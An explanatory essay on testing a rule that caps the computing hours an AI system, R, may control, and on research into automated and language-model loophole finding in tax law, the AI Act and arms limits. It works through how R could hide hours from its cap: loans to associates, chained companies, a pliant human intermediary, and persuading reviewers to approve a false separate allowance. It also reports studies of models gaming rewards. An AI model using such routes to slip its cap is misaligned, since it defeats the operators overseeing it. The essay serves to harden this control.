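Suppose R replaces its 50% stake in Company A with 49% and an option on one more percentage point. R's position is almost the same, so R's total should barely change. Plain threshold attribution fails this test because the total falls from 1,200 to 600. The finished rule passes because it counts the option as ownership, so the total stays at 2,150. If a programmer had left out the option rule, the total would be 1,746, and the drop from 2,150 would expose the mistake.

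The tester should set up both arrangements from scratch instead of having R sell a point. Under the finished rule, a sale doesn't lower the total until a reviewer approves it, so a test that began with a sale would pass even without the option rule.

The finished rule handles some other changes less well. The table assumes the reviewer who reads R's contracts certifies only the rights on the operator's list.

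| Change to R's arrangement | Total | Hours missed |
|---|---|---|
| R owns 49% of A and has an option on one more point | 2,150 | 0 |
| R owns 49% of A, and an associate that votes as R asks owns 1% | 1,746 | 404 |
| An associate owns R's half of A, bought with a loan from R that it can't repay, and R can seize the shares | 1,550 | 600 |
| An employee of Company D formally decides how D uses its hours, and always does what R suggests | 1,970 | 180 |

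Comparing pairs can miss an error that affects both cases alike. A program that always reported zero hours would pass all of these tests, so the operator also needs some cases with known answers, such as the sanctions office's five examples. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example. A program that taxes all income at 12% charges $2,400 on $20,000 instead of the correct $2,168, but it still passes a test that checks whether tax ever falls as income rises.

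They therefore compare more than two cases at once. One of their tests takes two incomes just below the boundary of a tax bracket and one just above it, and checks that the tax rate changes between them. If R owned 48%, 49% or 50% of A, the finished rule would give totals of 1,742, 1,746 and 2,150 hours. The first extra percentage point adds 4 hours and the second adds 404, so the tester can see that the total still drops suddenly when R's share falls below 50%.

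Writing such relations by hand is slow. Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023), in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, examined whether language models could draft them from tax publications. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues gave the job to one of several AI agents that write and test tax software together. Using a small model, the agents passed 45% of tests in the worst case, compared with 9% to 15% for larger models working alone. A 45% pass rate is still much too low for an operator to rely on the agents' work without checking it.

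The tester also has to decide which arrangements have the same real effect. Courts judge this after the event, but an operator can judge it partly in advance by simulation. The operator can tell a copy of R to run as many jobs as possible in a simulated market, then count the hours to get U directly. The accuracy of the result depends on the simulation, because a simulated associate does R favours only if somebody programmed it to.

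### Searching for schemes by program

A tester who writes pairs by hand will mostly think of tricks that are already known. After American tax auditors learned to detect a tax shelter called BOSS, they still missed a variant known as "Son of BOSS". Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, tried to predict such variants with a program called STEALTH. The program examined sequences of transactions that serve the same economic purpose but can have very different tax results, according to MIT CSAIL, the computing laboratory that ran the project.

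STEALTH models the people who design schemes and the auditors who look for them. A scheme is a series of exchanges between taxpayers and partnerships. An audit sheet gives it a score, s, for how suspicious it looks. If the scheme creates a deductible loss of L, its fitness is

L(1 − s)

and the audit sheet's fitness is the same number with a minus sign. A scheme with a loss of $100,000 and a score of 0.9 has a fitness of $10,000. One with a loss of only $40,000 but a score of 0.2 has a fitness of $32,000, so the search prefers it. The program evolves schemes and audit sheets together, favouring the fitter ones on each side.

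The researchers tested STEALTH on a known partnership scheme called iBOB, which artificially raises the recorded cost of an asset so that selling it shows less profit. The schemes and audit sheets kept adapting to each other in cycles. Real tax enforcement plausibly works this way, but the model covers only one part of tax law, and the program can't find schemes that depend on rules it wasn't given.

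*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) looks for differences in after-tax profit between otherwise equivalent plans. In its model, a multinational owns a patent and earns a fixed $1.13 billion a year from it in four countries. A program can create subsidiaries and license or transfer the patent. It then applies tax rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language. Every complete plan earns the same revenue, so after-tax profits should be roughly equal unless the law favours some legal structures.

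The plans' profits fell into sharply separated levels. The most profitable group of plans used two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times per plan, compared with 0.2 times in the next group. A second program, which searched for a rule describing the avoidance plans, recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a real scheme in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the rest of the corporate group.

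The paper reports an accuracy of 0.981 for the learned rule, a precision of 0.833, a specificity of 0.670 and a sensitivity of 0.994. These figures are inconsistent as labelled, but they agree with each other and with the paper's overall F1-score if the specificity and sensitivity labels are swapped. In that case, the rule flagged about two-thirds of the avoidance plans and less than 1% of the compliant ones. One in six flagged plans was still compliant, because only about 4% of all plans were avoidance.

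The researchers chose laws they knew contained the scheme, so the result doesn't show that the program would find an unknown one. They also found language models unreliable at translating law into Prolog. R's operator has less of this problem because its rule is already written for a program. The operator could reward a search program for U − T, the hours R can use minus the hours the rule counts, and let it try thousands of arrangements.

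### Asking language models to find schemes

In 2022 three researchers proposed Shelter Check, an AI system that would search tax law in its original wording. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) says Shelter Check is meant to let researchers, the tax authority, Congress and courts find tax schemes before accountants and lawyers do.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme later tested how well language models could devise tax schemes, in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They reconstructed 36 known schemes from public sources, and reconstructing each one took an expert at least nine hours. They gave two models the relevant law, the background facts and the goals, and asked for a scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 schemes that an expert judged to work, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven.

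One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a taxpayer holds 90% of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, one gaining $100 and the other losing $100. The fund closes the losing bet first, so $90 of the loss passes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, only $10 of the gain passes to the taxpayer. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $80, although the two bets together lost nothing.

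The models were worse at rejecting bad schemes. The researchers replaced one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could no longer work, then asked newer models whether it was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. Models released since then would probably do better, but the results suggest that a model's list of loopholes needs checking. Checking tax loopholes requires a specialist, and many charge more than $1,000 an hour. A program can do the checking for most of R's budget by calculating T and measuring U in the simulation.

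In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model inside simulated rule systems. For 32 of their 72 simulations, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They gave the model the rules and told it how it would be scored, but didn't tell it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the simulation added a patch, and the model received no reward for any later plan that broke the patched rules.

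The trained model rediscovered loopholes behind 61% of the removed amendments. In the airline ticket simulation, one plan matched nine of the ten. It included booking a connecting flight and getting off at the stop, which can cost less than a direct ticket to the same place.

Training explains only part of this. Without training, the same model rediscovered 54% of the loopholes when sampled equally often, possibly because it had already read about them. In 20 simulations set in fictional worlds, the untrained model scored 61%, against 52% for a model trained on those worlds. But models trained on the real regulations beat those trained directly on invented rules by more than 15 points at their best, which suggests they had learned something general about finding loopholes.

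The researchers continued five simulations for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches, partly because many patches blocked the wording of a plan but left its mechanism intact. R could get around the clause on options in the same way, by holding a loan that it can convert into shares, as the investor Matco did in *Deans Knight*. Liu and colleagues also measured how many separate patches each loophole needed. An operator could use that number to choose between adding another clause and adopting a standard, since a gap that has already needed several clauses will probably need more.

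The researchers recommend testing rules this way before they take effect and having experts check the results. They used the same language model to simulate the consequences of each plan and to match plans to amendments. The model's matches agreed with people's in 93 of 100 cases, but it is much less certain whether the plans would work in the real world.

### Ways around the AI Act and arms treaties

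*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for gaps in the EU's AI Act by reading it as an opponent would. It uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion, and sorts this conduct into three tiers. The last column applies each tier to R.

| What the company targets | Example under the AI Act | Equivalent for R |
|---|---|---|
| The law's scope | Put a person between the AI system and the people it affects | Put an employee between R and D's machines |
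| Exemptions | Present commercial work as scientific research | Present half of a job as R2's separate task |
| Categories with lighter duties | Distil a large model into a smaller one that stays below the computing threshold | Buy a finished result, which falls under a different limit |

The first example, a "human veneer", depends on how the Act defines an AI system. Under that definition, the system must run on machines and have some autonomy. A company could argue that a model which only gives advice to a person has no autonomy. But people tend to rely too much on such advice, so the risk may hardly change. The same weakness produces the 180 missing hours when D's employee always agrees with R. An operator could test the employee by slipping in 20 clearly bad suggestions. If he accepts all of them, R is in effect deciding how D uses its hours.

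Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little such conduct under the AI Act had been documented when they wrote, and that courts might reject some of the strategies. They rely partly on examples from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified.

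Arms limits have a longer record. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the tonnage of Germany's warships after the First World War, and Germany responded with the "pocket battleship", which carried unusually heavy guns for its size. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 led navies to build cruisers up to its limits, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 encouraged them to build small torpedo boats that fell outside its limits. Besides avoiding the limits in these ways, governments evaded them by understating how much their ships weighed.

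Export controls on computing have had similar problems. In the 1990s, buyers got around an American limit on powerful computers by linking several machines that were each below it. After the United States restricted chips with fast connections in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay within the limits. The United States tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia produced another chip, the H20, and the government added a licensing requirement in 2025.

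In most of these cases the designs clustered just inside the limit. R's operator could look for the same pattern once the budget takes effect. If R holds stakes of 49% in six companies and 50% in none, the threshold has probably influenced what it buys.

### What a reviewer should measure

A reviewer who has to approve an attribution rule should ask for three figures.

**The largest holding that escapes** is the highest value of U − T that testers can find while T stays under the cap. This figure means little unless they specify which arrangements they searched, because unwritten favours could hide any number of hours. Even without favours, the finished rule has a large gap. Under IFRS 10, 48% of the votes can give control of a company whose other shares are widely spread, but the rule counts only 48% of that company's hours unless the operator's list of control rights includes this kind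 of power.

An AI system with 600 hours of its own has room for 400 more under its cap. If it owns 48% of one such company, the company can hold 833 hours before the system reaches the cap. If a second company, 48% owned by the first, holds the hours instead, it can hold 400 / 0.48², or 1,736. A third company in the chain raises the limit to 3,617 hours, of which 3,217 are not counted.

Suppose the cheapest change that achieves the result is to get an associate to hold one point of A, which costs R $500 in fees and favours.

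| Rule | Hours that leave R's total | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold attribution | 600 | $0.83 |
| Finished rule, after a reviewer approves the sale | 404 | $1.24 |
| Proportional attribution | 4 | $125 |

An hour of computing costs $2 in the running example, which is more than it costs to hide an hour under the first two rules. Proportional attribution looks excellent only against this trick, because adding another company to a chain would avoid it far more cheaply. Testers therefore have to report the cheapest change they can find for each rule.

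The operator also needs to know the easiest way for R to get under its cap. R and R2 have 1,100 hours in their own accounts, so R would still be over the cap even if none of the companies' hours counted. If R used the loan to hide its half of A, and D's employee to hide 180 of D's hours, its total would still be 1,370. But if R also persuaded a reviewer that R2 deserved a separate allowance, the total would fall to 870. Testers should therefore try especially hard to get reviewers to approve a false application for a separate allowance.

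To measure how often the rule catches innocent arrangements, testers need a sample of ordinary investments, loans and contracts, chosen by someone who isn't trying to avoid the rule. They should report how many of these the rule overcounts and by how many hours, and what share of all the arrangements it flags are innocent. That share can be high even when the rule is rarely wrong, as the Double Irish experiment showed. The seizures of small businesses' cash show the harm this can do.

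The reviewer has to consider the figures together, because a new clause can improve one and worsen another. A rule that counted every computer in the world against R would let nothing escape, but it would also catch every innocent arrangement. If the operator counted all shares that secure R's loans, R could no longer hide 600 hours with a loan, but the rule would also catch ordinary loans that the borrower is repaying on time.

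### Whether to publish the rule

Publishing a rule lets more people test it, but it also shows anyone who wants to avoid it exactly what they have to get around. Blair-Stanek and colleagues faced a similar choice with their 36 schemes. They published five and shared all 36 with researchers at the tax authority. They withheld the other 31 from the public to keep them away from people who might use AI to help taxpayers, and out of the training data of future models, since the schemes would not be a fair test of a model that had already seen them.

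Keeping the rule secret from R would probably not work for long, because R could learn much of it by seeing which purchases the operator refuses. Secrecy would also prevent R from deliberately complying with the limits and outside suppliers from helping to enforce them. Publishing the text but withholding the program would achieve little, since R could write its own version of the program from the six clauses.

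The timing matters more. Suppose testers take half a month on average to find a particular gap, and R takes an eighth of a month. If both searches are random and start on the same day, the testers find the gap first only 20% of the time. With a month's head start, their chance rises to

1 − 0.8 × e⁻² ≈ 89%

The operator should therefore have the rule tested privately before R sees it, fix the gaps the testers find, and then publish the text. It should keep any unfixed gaps and some of the test cases confidential. If all the test cases were published, a programmer could adjust the program until it passed them, and nobody would know how it handled other cases.
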